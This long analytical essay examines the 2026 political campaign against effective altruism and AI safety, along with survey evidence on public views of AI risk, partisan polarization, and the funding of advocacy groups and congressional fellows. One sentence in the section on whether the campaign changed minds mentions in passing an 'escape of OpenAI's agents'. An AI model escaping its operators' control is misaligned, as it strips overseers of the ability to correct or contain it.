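A few days later Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed it. The administration's response then became much more personal. On September 14 Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he compared fear of AI to the investigation of his ties to Russia and to his impeachments. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House reposted it. *This obscure philosophy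 has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) links to the original post, which came from an account named for the chief technology officer, the job Michael holds. Michael also told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups connected to effective altruism. On September 16, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had suggested someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. The next day, Gold's (2026) Semafor article, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the online posts as a campaign by the administration that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

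The following week a memo attacking the movement circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it for Axios in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo's author, a political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House, claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network. The author called their ties to it "The Anthropic knot". Both Amodeis have denied being effective altruists.

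Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, when people at Anthropic asked about a meeting with Trump, White House officials had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

### Shrimp, open borders and gender

According to the memo, effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and legal protection for digital minds. It mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, but Curi and Caputo note that the memo didn't connect him to these issues, or connect the issues directly to Amodei.

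Some items on this list work because they are unfamiliar. Few voters have a settled opinion about shrimp welfare, so the memo's author could introduce it to them as a choice between shrimp and their own children. Most people would hear this hostile version before they heard an effective altruist reply that the question is whether a small sum could spare a very large number of animals some pain, and that nobody has to neglect their family to spend it.

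Abortion and immigration work differently, because voters have already taken sides on them. Forlini reports that some effective altruists have advocated open borders and some believe gender is a social construct, and that people trying to discredit the movement used both views in inflammatory social media posts. The economic argument for open borders is that workers earn far more after moving to a rich country. The view on gender has even less to do with how the movement ranks causes, and is common on the left, where most of its members are. A conservative who sees such a post learns mainly that the people worried about AI are on the other side.

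Concern about AI was not clearly tied to either party when Cruz and Sanders both responded to Coxon. Attaching it to immigration and gender could turn a politicized cause into a polarized one, because it gives Republican voters a reason to reject the concern without thinking about AI. Forlini writes that some people feared the attacks would destroy the emerging common ground on AI rules, although public worry about AI seems to have grown during the attacks.

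A critic on the left can use the same connections with different unpopular facts. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Readers of that magazine are unlikely to object to open borders but may well object to billionaires. Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, calling effective altruists' beliefs crazy and dangerous, and what they say about AI safety "bullshit".

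### The critics' case in their own words

Some critics of effective altruism have thought about it more carefully than the memo's author. An essay in the magazine Compact, which Pirate Wires (2026) reprinted that July, starts from the fact that parents love their own daughter more than a stranger on the other side of the world. It objects that effective altruists treat this preference as an evolutionary defect, because they believe every sentient being has the same moral claim on everyone else. The essay argues that human obligations come from particular places and relationships. In its view, people who ignore this can't see what makes a civilization worth preserving, and six grantmakers aligned with them gave away $1.25 billion in 2025.

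This objection is serious when the interests of countries conflict. If a slowdown made a catastrophe less likely but let China catch up, someone who gives Americans no special weight would accept that trade more readily than someone who does. Voters can reasonably want to know which sort of person is advising the government. But if AI could kill everyone, the daughter is at risk too, so the objection has much less force against that claim.

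The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published months before Coxon resigned, is about Humans First, a group that calls itself a nonpartisan movement of everyday people. The Dossier found that Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated the group while working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The group's website didn't mention Zhang or Agarwal. Joe Allen, an associate of the Trump ally Steve Bannon, became a co-founder. Before a rebranding, almost everyone on the group's Instagram account worked for an organization aligned with effective altruism. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* separately reports that Humans First grew out of a Center for AI Safety project and got its early money from Open Philanthropy.

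The complaint about concealment has a good factual basis. A group that asks conservatives to trust it as a popular movement should tell them who founded it. The Dossier also calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle", but gives almost no evidence for this. It cites no rule about political speech that the group has proposed. It says that organizations aligned with effective altruism have defined harmful content in a way that favors one side, but gives no example.

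Wang (2026) gives the fullest account of coordination in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleges a premeditated effort to use the OpenAI incident, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organize the letter. Wang links one of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, to a talk at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and a job at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, had given money to a political committee funded mostly by Anthropic through another group. Wang also notes that the two congressmen who introduced AI bills two days after the OpenAI disclosure had accepted donations from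 Anthropic.

Some of these links are stronger than others. Hedley's career shows a long involvement with the movement. Wang links Adler to it partly through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and so is unlikely to attract people who want less of it.

### What the connections prove

Wang's evidence shows that people who knew each other and shared some funders organized a letter on a subject they cared about. Advocacy groups do this all the time. To show premeditation, Wang would need evidence that someone had planned the campaign before the events it used. The first of those events was a security failure at OpenAI, which the company itself disclosed.

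Coxon's case is less settled. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher and not a spokesman for the administration, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon already firmly believed in AI doom when he joined the companies, and that an organized network helped him choose his moment. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon attracted the attention by accident, after a year in which dramatic AI results had made the public more willing to listen.

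Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) contains the most specific allegation. Its unnamed sources said that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any third party. One of them said that the firm had booked Nate Soares, a well-known AI safety advocate, in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. Nobody has confirmed this. If the firm started helping Coxon only after his post had spread, that would show that he accepted help. The claim about Soares matters more because, if true, it would mean someone knew about the announcement beforehand.

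Even if Coxon's announcement was planned, that would not show he was insincere. People plan how to announce things they believe, and Goertzel, who alleges the orchestration, calls Coxon's fears heartfelt. Coxon also resigned two months before his Anthropic equity vested, which would be a strange choice for someone after money. Critics of AI safety tend to accuse its advocates of both belonging to a doomsday cult and running a cynical ploy for the big AI companies. A large network could contain some of each, but it would be hard for one person to be both.

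There is also a limit to what a critic can achieve by discrediting a witness. The effect of a warning on a reasonable listener depends on how much likelier the warning is if the danger is real:

$$\text{odds after the warning} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{danger})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no danger})}$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be catastrophic, which is odds of 1 to 9. If researchers are four times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it is not, their warning raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If a critic then persuades the listener that these researchers would have given the same warning whatever the facts were, their warning is no longer evidence either way, and the listener goes back to 10%. To end up below 10%, the listener would have to believe that the researchers were more likely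 to warn people when AI was safe. Discrediting the researchers therefore removes a reason to believe in the danger, but it gives no reason to think AI is harmless.

### When a speaker's other beliefs are evidence

Someone's other beliefs are more relevant when they ask to be trusted than when they present evidence that others can check. If an alignment researcher publishes an experiment in which a model deceives its users, other people can repeat the experiment, and the researcher's views on shrimp welfare or gender make no difference to the result. If the researcher says "trust me, I have seen what is coming", the audience has good reason to ask about the researcher's honesty and judgment.

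In the popular version of the story, Coxon was a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. If he already expected catastrophe when he was hired, as Goertzel says, his resignation is much weaker evidence that he saw something alarming inside the companies. The support from Marks and Benton makes up for some of this weakness because they were in a position to know what their colleagues think, though it is less useful for judging whether those colleagues are right.

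Another belief that someone holds can also be a premise of their argument. Anyone who wants legal limits on what companies may do to AI systems, for the sake of the systems, has to assume that such systems could have interests, and opponents can fairly attack that assumption. But the assumption isn't needed to argue that the same companies should test whether their models can help make biological weapons.

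Beliefs matter more when a person wants discretion over others. Foundation for Freedom Online's example of Aviv Ovadya shows this better than the immigration views of METR's chief executive. In 2021 Ovadya suggested ways for Facebook to limit Trump's posts without banning him, including a seven-day delay and review by experts. Two years later OpenAI made him an adviser to a program on public participation in setting AI rules, including rules for how its assistants should handle public figures. A Trump supporter could reasonably want to know about the Facebook suggestions before trusting his advice to OpenAI, because both call for the same kind of judgment. METR's evaluators also use judgment in choosing and interpreting tests, and the best protection against bias there is to publish the methods and let other evaluators check the results.

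The memo's line about shrimp could be developed into a better argument. If effective altruists reached both a seemingly absurd conclusion about shrimp and their conclusion about AI by multiplying small probabilities by enormous numbers, then a person who is sure they are wrong about shrimp has some reason to distrust the method. This would count against someone who works on AI only for longtermist reasons, but much less against someone who has studied how current models behave and expects danger soon.

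Rejecting effective altruism is also a weaker reason to dismiss AI safety when people who don't use its method reach similar conclusions. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck both signed a declaration on AI that came out of a conference in New Orleans. The Dossier allows that they may be sincere and says they reached their views through "a distinctly conservative and biblical lens". It says the coalition's organizers "didn't build these views" but "harvested them". If that is right, a fear of advanced AI doesn't depend on effective altruism, and refuting the philosophy wouldn't change Bannon's or Beck's views.

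### Who amplified the attacks

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is the best attempt to find out who spread the September attacks. It appeared in Model Republic, which shares its social media accounts with The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. Johnston then sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left" and criticizing METR.

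All nine had long existed, and each rose sharply right after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes much of the activity to overlapping accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives who work for them. The accounts included those of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and advocacy groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* had earlier reported that Innovation Council Action had Sacks's blessing and planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections.

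Industry money does not fully explain the hostility to AI safety. Some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, among them the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. A few were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about safety as industry hype.

Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the results identify who was prominent in that group but don't measure what share of all the criticism came from the industry. A different set of keywords might have turned up more ordinary users. The sudden rise after September 8 could have come from a coordinated campaign or from many people reacting separately to the biggest AI story of the year. One of the nine lines of attack, that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, is also a normal position in a policy debate, and counting it alongside "doomer cult" makes the backlash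 look more uniform than it was.

Johnston concedes that AI safety groups are also well funded and deserve skepticism, and concludes that the accusation of running a messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much". This is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but the accusers' interests don't make their claims false either. An investor in AI companies who says a licensing law would protect the largest firms has an obvious interest in saying so, and could still be correct.

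There is now some evidence of payment, which is more informative than timing. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money over more than a year to share articles favorable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". One post carried an advertising disclosure that named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Most of the other posts disclosed nothing, so the finding that they were paid for is an inference. The articles also covered subjects such as chip sales to China, and it isn't known how many of the September posts about effective altruism were paid for.

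## What the public thinks of AI risk and of effective altruism

The September attacks could turn voters against AI safety only if voters already disliked effective altruism or learned to dislike it from the attackers. Few can have disliked it beforehand, because almost nobody knew what it was. Rethink Priorities measured awareness of effective altruism in early 2025, in the second wave of its Pulse survey, which covered about 5,600 US adults. It adjusted the results to match the population on age, sex, income, race, education, location and party.

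### Who has heard of effective altruism

About 12% of adults say they have heard of effective altruism when they see it in a list of terms. Much of this is guesswork, since 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The researchers therefore asked people who thought they understood effective altruism to explain it in their own words. They estimated that 1–2% of adults really knew of the movement if the explanations were read leniently, and fewer than 1% if they were read strictly. Neither estimate had clearly changed since the first wave in 2024.

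The movement's organizations and leaders were not much better known. Six percent of adults claimed to have heard of GiveWell and 4% of Open Philanthropy, compared with 62% for OpenAI. About as many claimed to have heard of William MacAskill as of a person the researchers had invented. Sam Bankman-Fried, at 20%, was far better known than the philosophers he said he was following, though fewer people recognized him than in 2024.

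Among the few who knew the movement, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. In October 2026 the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped start the movement, responded to the administration's attacks by saying that most people familiar with its tenets support it. His essay, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), cites The Economist for this, and Pulse's results are similar. But people who learn about effective altruism on their own are probably more likely than others to find it appealing, and a majority of 1–2% of adults makes very little difference in an election.

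People who also knew of FTX rated the movement lower, at 4.4 on average rather than 5.6 under the strict definition of awareness. The scandal may have caused their lower ratings, although people who follow financial news could be more skeptical of the movement for other reasons. If the scandal was the cause, it hurt the movement's reputation only among a very small group.

At the end of the survey, people who hadn't heard of effective altruism read a short description of it. The researchers described effective altruists as people who use reasoning and evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good, for example by comparing charities. They named global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI as the main causes. After reading this, 57% felt positive, 36% neutral and 7% negative. Democrats (67% positive, 4% negative) liked the idea more than Republicans did (50% positive,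 10% negative). Positive views had fallen slightly since 2024, most of all among Republicans, older people and people with less education. This decline came well over a year before the White House took up the subject.

An effective altruist could have written that description, which mentions factory farming but not shrimp welfare, and AI but not slowing it down. The 57% therefore measures how people respond to a friendly introduction, while many voters who first heard of the movement in September 2026 got a hostile one. The 36% who felt neutral presumably had the least reason to resist a hostile introduction.

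### Worry about AI among people who don't know the movement

In the same wave of Pulse, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and on society. It found that 19% didn't worry at all, 37% worried only a little and 29% a fair amount. Worry had grown since 2023, but not hugely. A randomly chosen adult from early 2025 would be more worried than one from April 2023 about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Most of the increase had happened by mid-2024. Rethink Priorities planned a third wave for later in 2025 to see whether worry was leveling off.

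About half the sample, 2,818 people, also rated statements about AI from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree):

| Statement | Average |
| --- | --- |
| AI raises ethical problems such as bias and loss of privacy | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Those ethical problems deserve attention over more speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Developers should speed AI up to gain its benefits | −0.3 |

The public mostly doesn't treat concerns about AI bias and extinction as rivals, although researchers who work on one have often treated those who work on the other that way. People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the others, and the ethical statement did better when it didn't disparage speculative harms.

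Agreement with the statements about risk rose from Republicans to independents to Democrats, and Democrats also worried more. In the same survey, Jacomassi had found about equal support across the parties for work on AI risk. Both findings can be true, since someone may worry less about a danger and still think it deserves some attention. Still, opinion on AI already differed slightly by party in early 2025.

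More than two-thirds of adults would rate the statements about risk above the one about speeding up, while only 1–2% could explain what effective altruism is. Public concern about AI therefore can't depend much on what people think of the movement. The movement may still have contributed to that concern indirectly, by funding research and advocacy that later reached the news. Voters could read that a test had found an AI model dangerous without knowing who had paid for the test.

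### The names people like and dislike

The organization behind Pulse has also run three pilot studies of wording. In one, about 2,100 US adults rated nine ideas on a seven-point scale. One group saw only the names, another saw only descriptions, and a third saw both. Longtermism rated poorly in all three groups, and more people chose it as their least favorite idea than any other. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular, though it covers many of the dangers that longtermists worry about. People seem to dislike the philosophy rather than the work it recommends.

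In a second study, about 1,200 UK adults rated both general ideas and specific causes. AI safety averaged 6.00 out of 7, catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving. Roughly 78% of people would be expected to rate AI safety above longtermism. Everyone rated every item, which encourages direct comparisons, so the gaps might be smaller if each person saw only one.

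The third study gave about 1,400 US adults either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. The moderate description of AI work was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one mentioned human extinction. Controversial descriptions were generally less popular. They greatly reduced support for farm animal welfare and the welfare of digital minds, but had almost no effect on support for pandemic preparedness. Even the moderate description of work for digital minds was unpopular. In a separate survey on AI concerns by Clearer Thinking, people similarly worried less about AI systems suffering than about any of 15 other issues.

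An AI safety group therefore loses no public support by leaving longtermism out of its leaflets. It's less clear how the public would react if an opponent linked the group to longtermism. The pilot studies asked people to rate AI safety and effective altruism as separate ideas, whereas opponents present AI safety as a front for effective altruism.

### Choosing between rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what people want from AI regulation without asking about any real law or politician. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. This means that if people choose options with a certain feature more often, the feature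 must be the reason.

Each proposal had a goal (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), an author (government or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They chose one from each pair and also rated both. Before each set of three, they read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area, with similar space given to each.

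People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. That gap is about four times the gap between government and firms, or between international and national rules. People had to choose one proposal from every pair, so the average proposal was chosen 50% of the time. This means they chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%.

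Those figures understate the preference. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same goal, so the goal couldn't affect the choice. If $p$ is how often safety won when the goals differed, then

$$0.43 \times 0.50 + 0.57 \times p \approx 0.56$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.6. When people had to choose between the two goals, they chose safety around 60% of the time. This is a clear preference but not an overwhelming one. People also rated the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so most of them were not against innovation.

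The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States. It was just as strong on the left as on the right, and ideology didn't predict whether people wanted AI regulated at all. People on the left were no keener on government authority, though Lundgren and Tallberg had expected them to be. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally tended to have a stronger preference for safety.

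This does not prove that AI is nonpartisan in America. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities rather than party, so a Trump voter who wants generous public services could count as being on the left. The main comparison also combines seven countries, so it could hide a division that exists in only one of them.

### Why local officials differed more than voters

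Elected Republicans and Democrats disagreed more than this about regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. In 2022, 75% of Democratic officials and 43% of Republican officials thought the government should regulate AI. By 2023 the figures were 84% and 68%, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16.

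Republican and Democratic officials had similar expectations of what AI would do, but they disagreed more about remedies, including rules to make AI systems safe and fair. For example, a Republican mayor and a Democratic mayor could both expect AI to spread misinformation but disagree about whether the federal government should act.

Hatz and colleagues' results differ from Lundgren and Tallberg's partly because the two studies asked different questions. Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment asked which of two regulations people preferred, so someone who wanted no regulation still had to pick one. Hatz and colleagues asked whether the government should regulate AI at all, and a belief in small government matters most for that question. The studies also took place more than two years apart and measured politics differently.

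Some of the difference is probably real. Officials have usually spent years in a party and know what its donors, activists and leaders want, while most voters have no reason to connect AI with their other political opinions. Politicians are also most likely to meet people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that these people preferred safety less strongly than everyone else.

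The divisions among officials may eventually spread to voters. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, on polarized issues, people tend to adopt the views of their own party's politicians and pay less attention to the arguments. This would threaten AI safety groups much more than the unpopularity of effective altruism does, because it would affect even people who never learn what effective altruism is.

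Republican leaders had not yet had this effect in spring 2026. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out, even though the administration was trying to deregulate the industry. Trump voters split 42% to 42% on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

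Another split, between liberals and conservatives, was opening at about the same time. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov had published these results by mid-September, so the White House's campaign almost certainly did not affect them.

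Conservatives' concern about AI risk held steady while liberals became more worried. If contempt for effective altruism had been driving conservatives away from the issue, their concern would probably have fallen. Conservatives might have become more worried too if their party's leaders had been less enthusiastic about AI, but the simpler explanation is that something changed among liberals. One obvious possibility is dislike of Trump and the technology executives around him.

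### The polls of September and October 2026

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on September 13–15, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and just as the administration's campaign was starting. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity (17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate). The total was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. Overall, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue.

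The 10-point gap between Harris and Trump voters is probably real. If each group had about 700 people, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 5 points. But a majority of Trump voters still saw at least a moderate risk, even though the president was calling the danger a hoax that same week.

About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. That is fairly generous, given that 74% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

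Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. AI alignment deals mainly with AI agents acting on their own. Safety standards for companies could help with both problems, and 86% supported them even if the standards slowed development.

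CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people and wanted to slow its development without stopping it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) says that these worries cross party lines, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that people had little confidence in either party to manage the technology. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good.

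The table lists the results broken down by party, ideology or vote. The gaps aren't strictly comparable, because liberals, Democrats and Harris voters overlap but aren't identical.

| Question | When | Left or Democratic | Right or Republican | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government should regulate AI (local officials) | 2022 | 75% | 43% | 32 |
| Same question | 2023 | 84% | 68% | 16 |
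| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| Same question | 2026 | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Positive about a description of effective altruism | Early 2025 | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| At least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | Sept. 2026 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Pause AI development | Sept. 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |

By these figures, opinion on AI risk went from barely polarized in early 2025 to somewhat polarized by late 2026. The gap was still much smaller than the 49-point gap Gallup found on climate change in 2017.

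### How much depends on the wording

People can be concerned about something they think very unlikely, so a survey that measures concern about AI risk can give a very different impression from one that measures how likely people think it is. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity, and 46% gave one of the two most concerned answers. Rethink Priorities asked that year how likely extinction from AI was. Only 9% of adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

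Answers to general questions about AI vary just as much. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March 2026 found that 26% had a favorable view of AI and 46% a negative one, The Washington Times (2026) reported. HarrisX interviewed 2,011 registered voters that July and found 56% favorable and 36% unfavorable, according to Barrab's *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*. The favorable share is unlikely to have risen by 30 points in four months, especially as most other surveys showed opinion getting worse. Semafor reported that a Gallup and Bentley University survey found that nearly four in ten adults say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

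None of these questions measures salience. In a conversation in the magazine The Argument, one speaker worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to the public. Another compared AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

### Whether the campaign changed anyone's mind

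Forlini wrote in late September that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism. But the article's only evidence is the Politico poll, and a single poll can't show growth. Polling also ended on September 15, before most people could have seen much of the attacks.

Quinnipiac offers a better comparison, since it asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March. This doesn't show that the campaign failed, either. Coxon's resignation, the escape of OpenAI's agents and the warnings from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman came between the polls and could have increased fear. The campaign could have offset any increase, or had no effect. The question was also about daily life, where extinction is not most people's first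 concern.

A more convincing test would compare changes within each party. The attacks were aimed mainly at Republicans, so if they worked, concern should have fallen among Republicans relative to Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a baseline, with answers by party from 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, before any of this happened. A later survey that repeated the same questions could show whether the parties had moved apart. It still couldn't separate the effect of attacks on effective altruism from the effect of Trump telling his supporters that the danger was a hoax.

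Only an experiment could show whether support for an AI rule depends on who backs it. Lundgren and Tallberg varied whether governments or firms would write the rules but didn't attach a party or a movement to any proposal. The surveys and wording tests above don't fill that gap. A researcher could show everyone the same rule, such as mandatory outside testing of advanced AI models, and randomly vary its sponsor. One group would see no sponsor. Others would read that the sponsor was a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or a nonprofit funded by effective altruists. A final group would read about the same nonprofit, along with a sentence attacking its funders' views on shrimp or immigration.

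If the plain effective altruism label made no difference but the hostile sentence lowered support, the movement's name would reduce support only when an opponent explained it. If support fell only among Republicans, the attacks could polarize the issue. If the senators' names mattered far more than either, advocates should worry less about their donors and more about which politicians speak for them. The experiment would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, and nearly 1,600 Republicans in each group to have the same chance of detecting it among Republicans alone.

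*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It reports a survey of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about what companies should do to control the output of AI systems. People in both countries strongly supported accuracy and preventing harm. They were more cautious about correcting bias and about having AI portray the world as it ought to be, and in the United States ideology mattered more for that last goal. This suggests that safety proposals lose some of their broad appeal when people see a political ideal in them. Opponents who connect AI safety with gender and open borders are trying to create that impression.

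### Obscurity protects advocates less with officials

Voters probably won't ask about effective altruism when an AI safety group knocks on their doors, but congressional staffers might. Pulse found that awareness of the movement was higher among people who were well paid, highly educated and between 25 and 45, and higher still among those who had attended certain elite universities. Many political staffers roughly fit this description, and their job includes reading memos and news articles about who funds whom.

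Officials who dislike effective altruism can act against it without convincing the public. They can refuse a meeting, leave a group out of a hearing or tell a company that its evaluator is unacceptable. The White House memo attacking the movement circulated among people with this kind of power, and a poll of 2,000 adults gives very little evidence of how they reacted. Public support for AI rules gives officials who already want such rules a good reason to pursue them, but officials who don't want them risk little by ignoring that support unless voters choose candidates based on their AI policies.

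The 1–2% figure is also from early 2025. Since then, the Pentagon has publicly attacked effective altruism, and The Economist has put the movement on its cover. More people must have heard of it by now, but nobody yet knows how many first heard of it from its opponents.

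## Money, conflicts of interest and the right to speak for the public

A senator may agree with the 86% of Americans who support safety standards for AI companies and still ask why a Facebook billionaire should pay for the staff who help write those standards. The senator is questioning the advocates' legitimacy. A group has legitimacy when people accept that it is entitled to influence public decisions.

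Having the right to speak for the public is different from being popular or correct. If a foreign government secretly paid for advertisements supporting a policy that most Americans already wanted and that would help them, Americans would still object when they found out. Conversely, the losers of an election usually accept that the winner may govern, even if they think the winner's policies are mistaken. A favorable poll can therefore show that most people agree with an AI safety group, but not that they chose it to speak for them.

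People also use "legitimacy" to mean that a group deserves its influence, whatever others think of it. An honest group can lose public acceptance because of a smear, while a dishonest group may stay accepted because it has hidden a donor well. Critics who write about AI safety groups' funding usually argue that the groups don't deserve their influence, and hope that officials will stop accepting it.

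People tend to judge a group's right to speak for the public by whether it is open about its funding, can reach conclusions its funders dislike, knows the subject, and can be held to account. Few groups do well on all four. In AI, expertise and independence are especially hard to combine. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which universities can't match. Many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Officials who want advice from someone with that experience will often end up asking a current or former company employee.

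### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, relayed the details. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied mainly on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans to license AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two of the committees developing AI rules.

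According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. Other critics feared that the fellows' network would draw Congress's attention toward long-term dangers and away from more immediate rules to restrict technology companies.

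The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship, which gives people with technical backgrounds about ten weeks of part-time training, helps them find a host office and pays them for a year or two. Open Philanthropy started the program and spent almost $3 million on the 2022 fellows. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that the funder had any say in choosing, training or placing the fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine.

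Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. He also said that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there.

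The arrangement was legal and had a precedent in the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Offices could refuse a Horizon fellow. The sums were small by Washington standards. Lazzaro notes that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 23 times what Open Philanthropy spent on that year's fellows.

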